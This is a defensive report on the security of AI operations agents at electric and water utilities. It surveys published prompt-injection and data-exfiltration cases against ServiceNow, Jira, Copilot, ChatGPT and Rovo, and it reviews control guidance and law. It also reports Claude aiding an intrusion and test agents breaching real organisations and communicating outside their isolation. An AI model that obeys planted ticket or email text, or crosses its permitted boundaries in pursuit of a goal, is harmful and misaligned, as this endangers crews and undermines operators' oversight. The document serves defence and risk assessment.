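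The agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. Checking that both the user and the agent had permission would not have prevented the copying, because the administrator was allowed to read both tickets. The rule that David C cites would have blocked it by limiting the agent to the privileges of the first ticket's author, who had no right to read the second ticket.

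The case also shows that default settings can undo the separation between an agent that reads and one that acts. One agent categorised tickets and another changed records, but ServiceNow by default grouped agents on the same channel into one team and let them find each other, so the first could recruit the second. Costello recommends separate teams for agents with different powers, and supervised mode for any tool that changes records or sends email.

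ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and, according to The Hacker News (2025), updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. That response leaves customers to address the risk themselves. A utility that follows only numbered vulnerabilities and software updates could easily have missed the risk, because there was no update to install.

Researchers at Cato Networks had demonstrated a similar attack a few months earlier with Atlassian's products, which include Jira for tickets and Confluence for documents. In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025), an outsider files a support ticket through the customer portal. A support engineer then uses an assistant to process the ticket through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. The assistant acts with the engineer's permissions,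 collects internal data and writes it back into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

For a utility, the nearest equivalent is a customer's fault report, which anyone can file. The stolen data leaves through the ticket, so blocking the agent's internet access would not stop the theft. The attack works only if the customer can read what the agent writes. A utility could therefore prevent the attack by never letting the agent write to fields shown in the customer portal, even if the agent can read everything the customer sends.

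Waizel and colleagues also describe a hypothetical attack that starts with a business partner's stolen email account. The intruder files a request that makes the assistant comment on every open ticket with a link to a fake internal page. An employee clicks the link the next day and downloads malware. At the example utility, a contractor's stolen login could start the same attack. The risk is that staff will trust a comment because their own system posted it.

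A third demonstration targeted a different company's product. In August 2025, Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs used a malicious Jira support ticket to steer the coding agent Cursor (Snyk, 2025). So a ticket can be dangerous to any agent that later reads it, including one that the ticket system's owner adds years after choosing the system.

### Emails, files and links that leaked data

The best-known case of this kind is EchoLeak, a flaw that the company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the attack. An outsider sent an email containing instructions, and Copilot, which could read the organisation's content, followed them. It retrieved data from outside the email and included that data in a request that the attacker could observe. The official records describe the flaw as needing no login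 and no action by the victim. The title of a case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), calls it the first real-world exploit of its type, where "real-world" means that the product was in commercial use. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). A utility that sets its repair deadlines by these scores would have treated the flaw differently depending on which score it used.

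The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the victim's computer, so the victim's employer might have had no trace of it. This weakens one of David C's few reasons for optimism, that failed attacks will show up in the logs. A utility whose agent runs on a supplier's servers needs the supplier's logs of every tool call, and the contract would have to guarantee access to them.

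*Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published by PromptArmor in August 2026, describes a flaw in Atlassian's assistant, Rovo. A user uploaded a file with a hidden injection and asked Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo did so, but it also added the contents of tickets and documents to a web address belonging to the attacker and opened it, without anyone having to approve the request. This worked even when the organisation had turned off web search, because that setting removed the search tool but left the tool that opens pages, so an administrator might have believed such a leak was impossible. If the user went back to the chat later, it showed only the suggested ticket changes.

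At the example utility, the lesson would apply to every switch in the agent's control panel. A setting called "remote access off" might stop the agent from suggesting a session but leave the tool that requests one available. The only reliable check is to turn remote access off, ask the agent to request a session, and confirm that the access system receives nothing.

Attackers could exploit two other flaws with a link instead of a document. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports that one click on a link could put an attacker's instructions into a user's Rovo session as trusted input. In June 2026, Varonis disclosed a similar flaw, SearchLeak, in Copilot's search. The Next Web reports that the link was on a genuine microsoft.com address, so ordinary filters were unlikely to flag it, and that one click could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files. Signed manuals and a separate store for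 tickets do not stop this kind of attack, because the attacker's text arrives as the user's own question. CaMeL's guarantee does not cover it either, because it assumes that the user's question is trustworthy.

### A confirmation that the attacker could send

The most severe of the ServiceNow disclosures came in January 2026, when AppOmni described a flaw in how outside chat programs logged in to ServiceNow's agents. Every customer's system shipped with the same secret, and anyone who had it could act as any user by supplying that user's email address, without a password or second login step. The flaw did not involve an altered document.

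Costello judged that without an agent, an impostor could at most have used this flaw to send a misleading message to a support worker, with no way to read the reply. With an agent, the impostor could create an account and give it the administrator role. Few cases show so directly how much an agent can add to the harm from an ordinary security flaw.

The agent's tool was in supervised mode, so it required confirmation before creating the account and again before granting the role. This approval step worked as designed but gave no protection. The attacker could answer both prompts without seeing them, because the confirmations went through the same channel as the request and carried the same false identity.

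A utility could repeat this mistake by letting technicians confirm an agent's requests in the same chat window where they made them. Someone who stole a technician's chat session could then both request remote access and confirm the request. Separating the requester from the approver therefore requires a separate login to a different system. At the example utility, the shift supervisor approves access requests in the access system, which meets this requirement as long as nobody adds an "approve" button to the chat.

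### How vendors responded

The table compares the cases. Every "demonstrated" entry comes from the researchers who found the flaw.

| Case | Entry point | Whose access the attacker used | Vendor's response | Exploitation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Outsider's email | Copilot's access to the organisation's content | Fixed on Microsoft's servers | None known against customers | *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* |
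| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | Outsider's email | The user's Gmail account | Fixed in early August 2025 | No public evidence of victims | *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* |
| Jira, 2025 | Customer's support ticket | The support engineer's | No fix described | Demonstrated | Waizel and colleagues |
| ServiceNow, 2025 | Low-privilege user's ticket | The administrator's | Changed its documentation | Demonstrated | AppOmni |
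| ServiceNow, login flaw | Chat interface | Any user whose email address was known | Fixed in seven days | No evidence of it | AppOmni |
| Rovo, file | File the user uploads | The user's | No fix by 5 August 2026 | Demonstrated | PromptArmor |
| RovoBlast | Link the user clicks | The user's | Fixed on 8 July 2026 | Demonstrated | Varonis |

Vendors seem to repair ordinary software faults faster than they deal with hostile content. ServiceNow closed the login flaw a week after AppOmni reported it, replaced the shared secrets and removed the powerful agent. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and GCVE's public record also lists exploitation as "none". Customers who ran the software on their own servers had to install the update themselves, so a utility with infrequent maintenance windows would have stayed exposed longer.

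The two Rovo flaws are a closer comparison because they affect the same product. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Atlassian fixed the link flaw on its servers and that its finder confirmed the fix. The file attack still worked 74 days after PromptArmor reported it. Customers had no patch to install for either flaw. They could reduce their exposure to the file attack only by limiting which applications and groups could use Rovo.

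EchoLeak and ShadowLeak show that vendors can break an attack chain that begins with hostile content. But they can do so by closing the route through which data leaves, without making the model any better at ignoring strangers' instructions. Copilot later had another flaw, SearchLeak, so one fix should not be taken as proof that the next attack will fail. When a vendor announces a fix, it is useful to ask which of the five links it breaks.

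### An intruder on a water utility's business network

All the office attacks depend on someone getting text in front of the agent. An intrusion in Mexico shows that this is realistic for a utility. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the intrusions, most of them malicious scripts written by AI, and published its findings in May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*.

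Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intruder who had compromised a utility's business network by January 2026 and used Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passes data between the business network and the control systems, and identified it as a valuable target, although the intruder had shown no earlier interest in control systems. Claude then studied the vendor's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them on the server's login page. All of them failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

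The firewall and password between office systems and OT therefore worked as intended. An operations agent could have given the intruder a way around them. Dragos doesn't mention tickets or manuals, so what follows is inference. An intruder with broad control of a business network could probably also reach the maintenance system, which is on that network. If the utility had run an agent like the one in the example, the intruder could have written on a ticket instead of guessing a password, and a supervisor might have approved the resulting remote session. In the formula for the five-link chain, p₁ would be close to 1.

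The intruder's use of vendor documentation points to a second risk. An agent that answers questions from a utility's manuals is as helpful to an intruder with a stolen staff login as to a technician. In less time than the intruder would need to find the right file, it could explain which device controls a pump and how engineers connect to it. The search tool should therefore have limits on what each user can ask about, even though it ranks lowest on the example utility's list of consequences.

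Lee writes that several groups of intruders have moved on to mapping how physical processes work, and have stolen configuration files and alarm data from industrial networks. Someone with a transformer's real alarm history could write a contractor's note that matches it, making a false maintenance ticket more believable.

Dragos found no new attack techniques in the Monterrey case and does not think current models bring new abilities specific to industrial systems. However, the AI identified the route towards OT within hours of gaining access to the business network, considerably faster than a person without industrial knowledge would have. Staff therefore have less time to notice an intruder before the first altered ticket appears.

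### Agents that exceeded their task without hostile text

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring software worked.

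Anthropic disclosed similar breaches the same month. Its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cyber-security at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER that infrastructure operators should treat these incidents as near-misses. He describes the attacks as side effects of the agents' attempts to reach another goal, with no sign of malicious use. An agent at a utility could therefore take a harmful action even if no one had altered the documents it reads. Screening for hostile text or signing manuals would not have prevented these attacks.

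An operations agent could also exceed its task in less dramatic ways. It might close tickets for unresolved faults if told to reduce the alarm backlog. If asked to get a vendor's diagnosis quickly, it might request a longer session than the job needs to avoid asking again. Narrow permissions and gates still work in these cases because they apply to the call itself, regardless of why the agent made it. This is a strong argument for funding them first if a utility can't afford every safeguard.

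The laboratory agents were in hacking tests and had the tools and goals that such tests involve. An agent with five tools and no general network access has far fewer ways to do harm. The incidents show that current models can cross boundaries their owners thought were firm to pursue a goal, but we can't estimate from them how often a maintenance assistant would do so.

Two details of the incidents apply more directly to utilities. First, the agents communicated through a shared space that they could all write to. A ticket system that several agents read and update is also such a space, so one agent could treat another's mistaken comment as evidence. Second, the incidents began in test environments that turned out to be connected to the outside world. A utility that tests an agent on a copy of its access system should first confirm that the copy can't open a real gate.

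### Why the published cases can't give a rate

Researchers choose to examine products that many companies use and that they can obtain. An assistant built for one utility meets neither condition, so outsiders may never test it, and a lack of published flaws would be little evidence that it is secure. PG&E and CAISO described plans and early trials, but operators' own accounts are biased towards successes because an organisation has less reason to publicise a tool that disappointed it.

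The reports show that certain attacks worked, but they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed or how many organisations are exposed. They don't state how many products the researchers tried without success, how many attempts each attack took, or how many organisations run agents with similar permissions. AppOmni says that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use ServiceNow's assistant or chatbot applications, but this figure covers only one company's customers and doesn't show how many of them let an agent change records without approval.

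"No known exploitation" is also weak evidence that no attack has occurred, because a successful attack may leave little trace. Rovo's chat history looked normal afterwards, and ShadowLeak's request never passed through the victim's computer. Lee adds that too many industrial operators can't tell whether an incident in their OT was caused by an attack, a malfunction or a mistake. If a false work order sent a crew to the wrong transformer, the utility might record it as a clerical error.

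Many of those who found these flaws also sell a remedy. AppOmni (2025) announced a product to protect ServiceNow's agents in November 2025, and its account of the ticket attack recommends that product several times. Cato's report ends with the company's own security controls. Lee reports that companies with full monitoring of their OT contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 across the industry. His company sells such monitoring, and firms that buy it are probably better run in other ways too.

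This doesn't make the findings false, and some parts are better supported than others. ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour that AppOmni reported, and a third party recorded Atlassian's repair of the link flaw. A utility can rely on confirmed mechanisms like these when it designs its own tests. It should give much less weight to a finder's claim that a flaw is the most severe yet discovered, as AppOmni said of the ServiceNow login flaw.

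## What official guidance and law require

There is plenty of official advice for a utility that wants to give an agent these five tools, but most of it is voluntary. Most of the binding rules predate such agents. Their requirements cover people, computers that can affect the grid, and confidential information, so a utility first has to work out which of these an agent resembles.

### Advice on AI in control systems

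*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the official guidance that comes closest to covering an operations agent. CISA wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies come from seven countries. The document states that it is voluntary and imposes no requirements.

Its firmest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can be unreliable and can invent plausible facts. Safety here means physical safety. The example agent makes such a decision when it concludes from the bulletin that a crew can inspect the transformer in service with the fans off. The agent runs on an office computer and commands no equipment, but a wrong conclusion would put the crew in danger. A utility that followed this warning would have an engineer or a fixed rule make that decision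 and use the agent only to fill in the form.

CISA prefers network designs in which OT systems push data out to the AI, so that the AI needs no standing connection into them. The agent would read the transformer's load from a copy that the control system sends out, without logging in to that system. This protects the control system from the agent's software, but not from a bad work order.

The agencies also want logs to identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines. The example utility doesn't do this because it uses a shared service account. The advice in effect treats an agent as a third kind of actor, which the older binding rules do not.

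Some of the most useful advice is about contracts. They should require a supplier to tell the utility if it finds signs that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and they should let the utility control whether AI features are on. CISA also recommends particular protection for network diagrams, asset inventories and safety documents, because they stay useful to attackers for years. An agent's document store gathers all of these in one searchable place. A supplier's certificate of compliance with international AI standards may give little assurance, because the agencies consider the current standards to be aimed mainly at office IT.

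### Five groups of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance of May 2026 covers agents in IT environments and refers readers to CISA's principles for OT. It sorts the risks into five groups and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

| Risk group | The agencies' scenario | A counterpart at the example utility |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts, and an attacker uses it to approve payments | One service account can do anything that any user might ask for |
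| Design and configuration | An agent that triages support tickets relies on old authorisation decisions after an attacker compromises an add-on | A scheduling add-on for work orders can also request site access |
| Behaviour | An agent that installs patches also deletes firewall logs because somebody asked it to | An agent told to inspect a fan controller also clears the alarm history |
| Structural | Agents pass unclear tasks to one another, and a malicious tool spreads false information among them | One agent's mistaken summary of a ticket becomes another agent's fact |
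| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment and nobody can tell which one caused it | The log names the service account but not the passage that led to the request |

The procurement scenario is an example of the confused deputy problem, and its audit logs look legitimate, as they would after the ticket attack. In the patching scenario, an insider's request combines a proper task with an improper one. The agent carries out both because its own permissions allow it and it never checks whether the insider belongs to the privileged IT group.

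In the first three scenarios, the attacker gets in through a compromised tool, a compromised add-on or a typed request, not an altered document. Even the ticket-triage scenario has no ticket containing malicious instructions. The agencies discuss indirect prompt injection elsewhere, with phishing emails and web searches as examples. But a utility that used the scenarios as its test plan would examine its permissions closely and might never test how its agent handles a malicious instruction in a ticket.

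The document's broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this rules out most of the example agent's tasks, because access requests and switching proposals are not low-risk and searching relay settings is sensitive. The same document also describes human approval for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents were never involved in them. These two pieces of advice fit together best as stages. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends starting with restricted access and increasing it in phases, with continuing evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw it. The example utility would then start with searches of unrestricted manuals and need a documented reason for each tool it added.

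### Approval and rollback

Under the chapter on operation, system designers or operators must decide which actions need human approval, and must not leave that decision to the agent. The example utility breaks this rule without anyone having noticed, because with automatic release switched on, the agent makes that decision whenever it files an order as a routine inspection.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises ranking actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval wherever a mistake would have serious consequences. Its examples of such actions are system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records, so a utility has to add its own, such as work on equipment while its cooling is off. Under the guidance, approval by several agents is acceptable when the stakes are moderate, but a person should also approve high-stakes actions. The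 safety adviser's mixed results in the nuclear control-room simulation are a reason to be cautious about relying on agents' approval alone.

The agencies also want operators to test whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including human approval. They set no pass mark, so a supervisor who refuses one bad request in seven would satisfy the advice to have a human in the loop just as much as one who refuses nearly all of them.

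In this guidance, rollback mainly means returning software to a known-good version or taking away autonomy that an agent has misused. Both are useful, but neither can recall a crew that has already been sent out, so a utility that lists "rollback" among its safeguards should state for each tool what it can restore and how quickly. CISA adds a related precaution for OT, which is to set a performance threshold below which staff go back to working without the AI. This works only if staff still remember how to do the work themselves.

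The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents taking privileged actions use credentials issued only when needed and give fresh cryptographic proof of their identity before every call. These measures stop an impostor who has copied an old key, but they would not stop the ticket attack, because there the real agent makes the request.

### Zero trust for operational technology

Zero trust is an approach to security in which a system checks every request afresh, even those from inside the network. It is well suited to defending against the ticket attack, which starts with a contractor's stolen login, because it assumes that an intruder has already got in.

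CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other American departments and agencies, strongly recommends a jump host for remote access, meaning a hardened computer at the edge of the OT network through which every remote user must pass. The jump host can require a second login factor, record the session and enforce a time limit. According to the document, operators often confine vendors to narrow maintenance windows. A two-hour window set by the work order would cut the intruder's 48-hour session to two hours, if the agent could not set the window itself.

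The paper also advises against connecting IT and OT identity systems. An agent's office account should therefore give no access to a controller, even if an intruder takes over the account.

CISA's advice on equipment changes suggests a defence against altered bulletins. CISA wants any change to an OT system to go through engineering, safety, operations and maintenance reviews and formal authorisation first, with a full backup before and after the change. A technician would have to go through all of this to raise a temperature limit in a controller, but someone who raises the same limit in a bulletin may face only a document controller who checks the revision number. Once an agent acts on the bulletin, the two edits have similar effects, so it would be reasonable to give changed limits in the document store an engineering and safety review too.

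American defence agencies have published their own zero trust guidance for operational technology (OT). MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance* reports that the Pentagon listed 105 activities and outcomes for OT in November 2025, of which 84 are minimum targets. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports a further information sheet of 8 October 2026, aimed mainly at national security systems and defence contractors. The announcement includes no deadline. A utility that serves a military base may find these expectations in its contract, but for other utilities they are advice.

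### NIST's unfinished work

NIST has begun to write guidance that could fit an operations agent better. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note dated 7 April, proposes a profile that would adapt NIST's general AI framework to critical infrastructure. Its examples include agents that respond to cyber incidents within tested and verified guardrails, and diagnostic assistants that give traceable, auditable reasons for their recommendations. The diagnostic example closely resembles an assistant that reads manuals.

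The note includes a question for operators about which existing policies need reinterpreting before they can apply to AI in infrastructure. It is a plan for guidance, so a utility can't yet comply with it. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the general framework is also under revision. NIST has released its separate profile on cyber-security and AI as a preliminary draft. A supplier that advertises alignment with NIST should say which document and version it means.

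The American texts have also become harder to find. ExecutiveGov reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", with the same legal meaning. The NSA used the new term in a title on 16 October. A NIST page updated the day after the order uses "SI" in most places but keeps "AI" in one heading. Compliance staff should search for both terms, since a document about super intelligence may also cover less advanced systems.

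### Is an agent a user or a system under the NERC standards?

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the bulk electric system, broadly the network at 100 kilovolts and above. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and penalties for violations can exceed $1 million a day. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover security, and their stricter requirements apply to computer systems whose misuse could quickly disrupt the grid.

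Most of a distribution utility's equipment falls outside these standards, so the table assumes that the example utility also owns a transmission substation that they cover. It shows how an agent would probably fit each standard, although an auditor could read some of them differently.

| Standard | What it controls | Where an agent fits |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-004 | Training, background checks and authorisation of people who have access | Neither user nor system, since nobody can run a background check on it. The staff who administer it may be covered |
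| CIP-005 | Remote sessions into protected networks | A system if it opens a session itself, and outside the definition if it only asks for one |
| CIP-006 | Entry to protected rooms and sites | Neither, since it never enters. The visitor needs authorisation or an escort |
| CIP-010 | Changes to the software, ports and patches on protected systems | A system if it runs on a protected computer, where a new model version would probably count as a change |
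| CIP-011 | Confidential information about protected systems | A system that stores or handles the information |

CIP-005 requires a second login factor for interactive remote access, which NERC defines as access that a person initiates, excluding communication between systems. If the utility let its agent open sessions directly, it might conclude that this requirement did not apply, even though a language model would control the sessions and a stranger's text could influence them. The duties to identify vendors' active sessions and be able to cut them off would still help, because they cover both interactive and system-to-system access.

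In the running example, the agent only files a request and the vendor's engineer connects. Because the engineer is a person, the ordinary duties apply in full. But a second login factor proves only that the account's owner is connecting. If the intruder controls a vendor account that the utility has set up for remote access, the login succeeds, and the remaining question is why a supervisor approved the session.

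Site entry is better protected because CIP-006 requires a continuous escort for any visitor without authorisation, whatever the agent has requested. That protection depends on the list of authorised people, so the agent must not be able to change it.

CIP-004 and CIP-011 require a utility to authorise each person's access to protected information, but the agent's service account may be able to read all the protected information in the document store. A technician who is not authorised to see the substation's network diagram could then ask the agent to describe it. To comply, the utility has to ensure that the search tool applies the technician's permissions before it retrieves anything.

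### The AI Act and NIS2 in Europe

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which now apply from December 2027.

Whether an operations agent qualifies depends on its intended purpose. A tool that finds pages in manuals probably doesn't, but one whose answer determines whether a crew works on a transformer in service is much more likely to, because a wrong answer endangers the crew. The utility can also change a product's classification by using it differently. If the utility adopts a supplier's general assistant for safety decisions, it may take on the duties of a provider, which are heavier than those of a user.

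For a high-risk system, the provider must build in automatic logging, human oversight and resistance to attempts to manipulate the system through its inputs. The oversight rules specifically mention automation bias. The utility, as user, must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and ensure that input data under its control are relevant to the system's purpose. Because a retrieved bulletin is input data and the utility controls the document store, this last duty could support a requirement to remove superseded revisions, though "relevant" is a weak standard for the limits in a bulletin, which have to be correct.

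NIS2, the EU's cyber-security directive, applies to many energy and water companies through national laws. It has no separate rules for AI agents, but it requires security measures for all of a company's network and information systems, including access control, suppliers' security and incident handling. It defines security to include the integrity and authenticity of stored data, which covers an unauthorised edit to a bulletin. If a resulting incident is significant, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, and it would miss both deadlines if it recorded a false work order as a clerical error.

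The advice and the rules bear on the five tools as follows.

| Tool | What the advice would change | Binding duties that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Search documents | Keep sensitive engineering data off outside companies' models | CIP-011 for protected information, NIS2 |
| Read ticket | Give the text less trust than controlled documents, and filter it | NIS2 |
| Create work order | Let fixed rules decide which orders a supervisor reviews | The AI Act, if the agent decides whether work is safe |
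| Request access to an asset | Use short, single-purpose credentials and a jump host | CIP-004, CIP-005 and CIP-006 at covered sites, NIS2 |
| Propose a switching step | Keep the safety decision with the system operator | The AI Act, if operators rely on the agent for safety |

### Does following ISA/IEC 62443 leave little risk?

Many engineers would say that industry already has a suitable standard in ISA/IEC 62443, an international series on the security of industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and allows communication between zones only through defined channels called conduits. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, says that a company following the series "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that the network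 blocks any communication not explicitly allowed, so an AI feature inside a controller can't reach anything outside its zone.

His argument is a good one for that kind of AI, and the intrusion in Monterrey, which stopped at a login page, supports it. In the same article, Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation agrees that AI doesn't fundamentally change how companies should manage security.

The argument doesn't apply to an agent that works through permitted channels. The contractor is allowed to write on the ticket, the agent is allowed to read it, the access system is allowed to accept the agent's request, and the vendor is allowed to connect through the jump host once a supervisor approves. An engineer who inspected every conduit would find each one working as designed. The harmful part is the content of a permitted message, and a work order doesn't need a conduit into the control zone.

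CISA warns that segmentation alone is not foolproof because of faults such as misconfigured networks and overly generous access rules, but a misleading ticket can work without those faults. Mike Carr of Xona Systems comes closer to addressing this problem in Food Engineering. He recommends isolating AI tools from production equipment and requiring human approval before anyone implements the tools' recommendations.

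Besides zones and conduits, the series has requirements on user permissions, system integrity and suppliers' practices. These would limit what an intruder could do with a session. A utility should follow the series and treat the contents of tickets and manuals as a separate risk.

### Which duties reach an altered document

The binding rules mostly apply after the intruder's line in the ticket has had its effect. The NERC standards restrict who can use access after somebody has granted it, and NIS2 requires control of the contractor's login in the first place. Neither requires a utility to prevent ticket text from determining which vendor account is used. The AI Act's requirement to resist manipulated inputs comes closest, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

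Fewer of these rules cover the altered bulletin. Before a utility installs new software on a covered system, CIP-010 requires it to verify the software's source and integrity where the supplier provides a way to do so. A signature on a manual would allow the same check, but the requirement doesn't extend to manuals. CIP-011 protects the confidentiality of information, so a utility that encrypts a false limit and restricts who reads it could still comply fully. NIS2 covers the unauthorised edit, but if the maker published the wrong figure, no intruder has touched the data and the case looks like a product defect. The most relevant advice for that situation comes from the Australian Signals Directorate, which recommends confirming critical facts in an agent's output against more than one source.

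OSHA's regulation on electric power work, which is older than the security rules, may protect the crew better than any of them. It requires an employer to determine, before work starts, the existing conditions of equipment that affect the safety of the job. A load too heavy for a transformer to carry without its fans seems to be such a condition. The duty applies whether the false limit came from an intruder, a typing error or the maker, and an employer can't meet it by showing that an agent read the bulletin correctly.

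## What an assurance case for such an agent must show

Official guidance sets no pass mark for an agent that raises work orders or requests access, so a utility has to choose its own and justify it. Engineers in other dangerous industries do this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe and secure for a stated use. For an operations agent, most of the work is deciding which parts of the argument can rest on test results and which need a limit that software enforces.

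### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and security engineers later borrowed the method. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

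People often leave out the argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a utility claims that no ticket can change the vendor account on an access request, and its evidence is 500 test tickets that all failed to do so. On their own, the tests cover only those 500 wordings. If the utility can also show that the access system always takes the account from the contract register and ignores any account in the request, the wording no longer matters, and the tests only have to confirm that the software works as designed.

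Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are doubts that would break the argument if true. For example, the contract register might import vendor names from old tickets. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes building confidence in a safety claim by repeatedly raising and answering such doubts.

Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes paperwork for approving a decision somebody has already made. They also criticise the many safety cases for advanced AI models that rest on testers finding nothing wrong with the finished model. They point out that engineering decisions throughout development make an aircraft safe, and that test flights are only part of the argument for its safety. A utility would make the same mistake if it bought a finished agent and relied on testing alone to show that it was safe.

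### Attempts to write cases for language models

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three arguments that an AI system is safe: it cannot cause harm, controls prevent it from causing harm, or it can be trusted not to cause harm. The paper examines the first argument for cyber attacks. An agent that can request access to a substation can cause harm, and the red-teaming results rule out relying on trust, so a utility has to argue from controls.

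Lee, Zhu and colleagues offer a reusable template and apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates government tenders. They note that the owner of an AI application often rents its model from another company, which may change the model without notice. The system in use may then differ from the one that passed the tests, a problem that was rare in older safety cases.

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, tested how much different kinds of evidence add to one another, using 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent for a simulated telephone company. The benchmark, which scored outcomes, failed 231 runs. A program that compared every step with written rules raised the number of flagged runs to 391. In 30 runs, the agent broke the rules by restoring a phone line after reading that its contract had ended, and the benchmark scored 22 of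 those runs as successes. A utility that checked only whether the right work order appeared could miss the same kind of failure.

Two more checks brought the total to 407. Huang doesn't count the remaining 49 runs as safe, because each check looks for one kind of failure and they could all miss a different kind. A gate would have refused all 30 restorations. If every relevant call passes through it, the gate supports a stronger claim than any count of clean runs, but only about the system with the gate installed.

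### How one access request can go wrong

Before writing claims, the utility needs a list of what could go wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and its security extension, STPA-Sec. Analysts use STPA to find inadequate control of a system, including unsafe interactions between parts that all work correctly. The method suits the ticket attack, in which the ticket system, the agent and the access system all worked as designed.

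*RL-STPA* (2026) sets out the method in five steps. Applied to an access request that names the wrong asset, they would go as follows:

1. Define the losses and hazards. The losses are an injury or damaged equipment. The hazard is that somebody can change a controller that has nothing to do with their job.
2. Draw the control structure. The technician asks the agent, the agent files a request, the shift supervisor approves it, and the access system opens the session. The session log reports back on what happened.
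3. Identify the unsafe control actions.
4. Work out how each one could come about.
5. Write a requirement that prevents it.

For the third step, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six ways an action can be unsafe. The examples for the access request are invented.

| How "open a session" goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The vendor can't reach a failing fan controller and the transformer overheats |
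| Incorrect | The session opens on transformer 41 when the job is on transformer 14 |
| Mistimed | The session opens while a crew is working on the transformer |
| Wrong order | The vendor gets in before staff have saved a copy of the settings |
| Prolonged | The session stays open for 48 hours for a two-hour job |
| Stopped early | The session closes halfway through a change and leaves a mixture of old and new settings |

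A session on the wrong transformer could happen in at least five ways. An intruder could edit the transformer's number in the ticket, or a contractor could mistype it. The agent could take the number from the manual of a neighbouring unit. Two transformers could share one network connection, so that a session on either gives access to both. Or the supervisor's screen could show the job title without the number. Reviewers who looked only for hostile text would find only the first of these.

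The assurance case must show that the access system opens a session only after the controller has reported its serial number and that number matches the asset on an approved work order. It must also show that the session is limited to that controller. Engineers can test this by requesting sessions with swapped serial numbers. If the work order names the wrong transformer, the check will still pass, so someone at the site must confirm the serial number, or it must be checked against a live alarm, before the work order is approved.

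Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, apply STPA to an agent that manages a calendar. In their example, the agent moves a meeting and, in its email to colleagues, reveals that the user has a medical appointment. No attacker is involved. They turn each requirement into a rule that software outside the agent enforces, and sort the rules into four types. For access requests, the utility might:

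- block any session whose vendor account came from a ticket
- require a comparison of the settings after every session
- allow a read-only session for a contracted vendor if the asset has an approved work order
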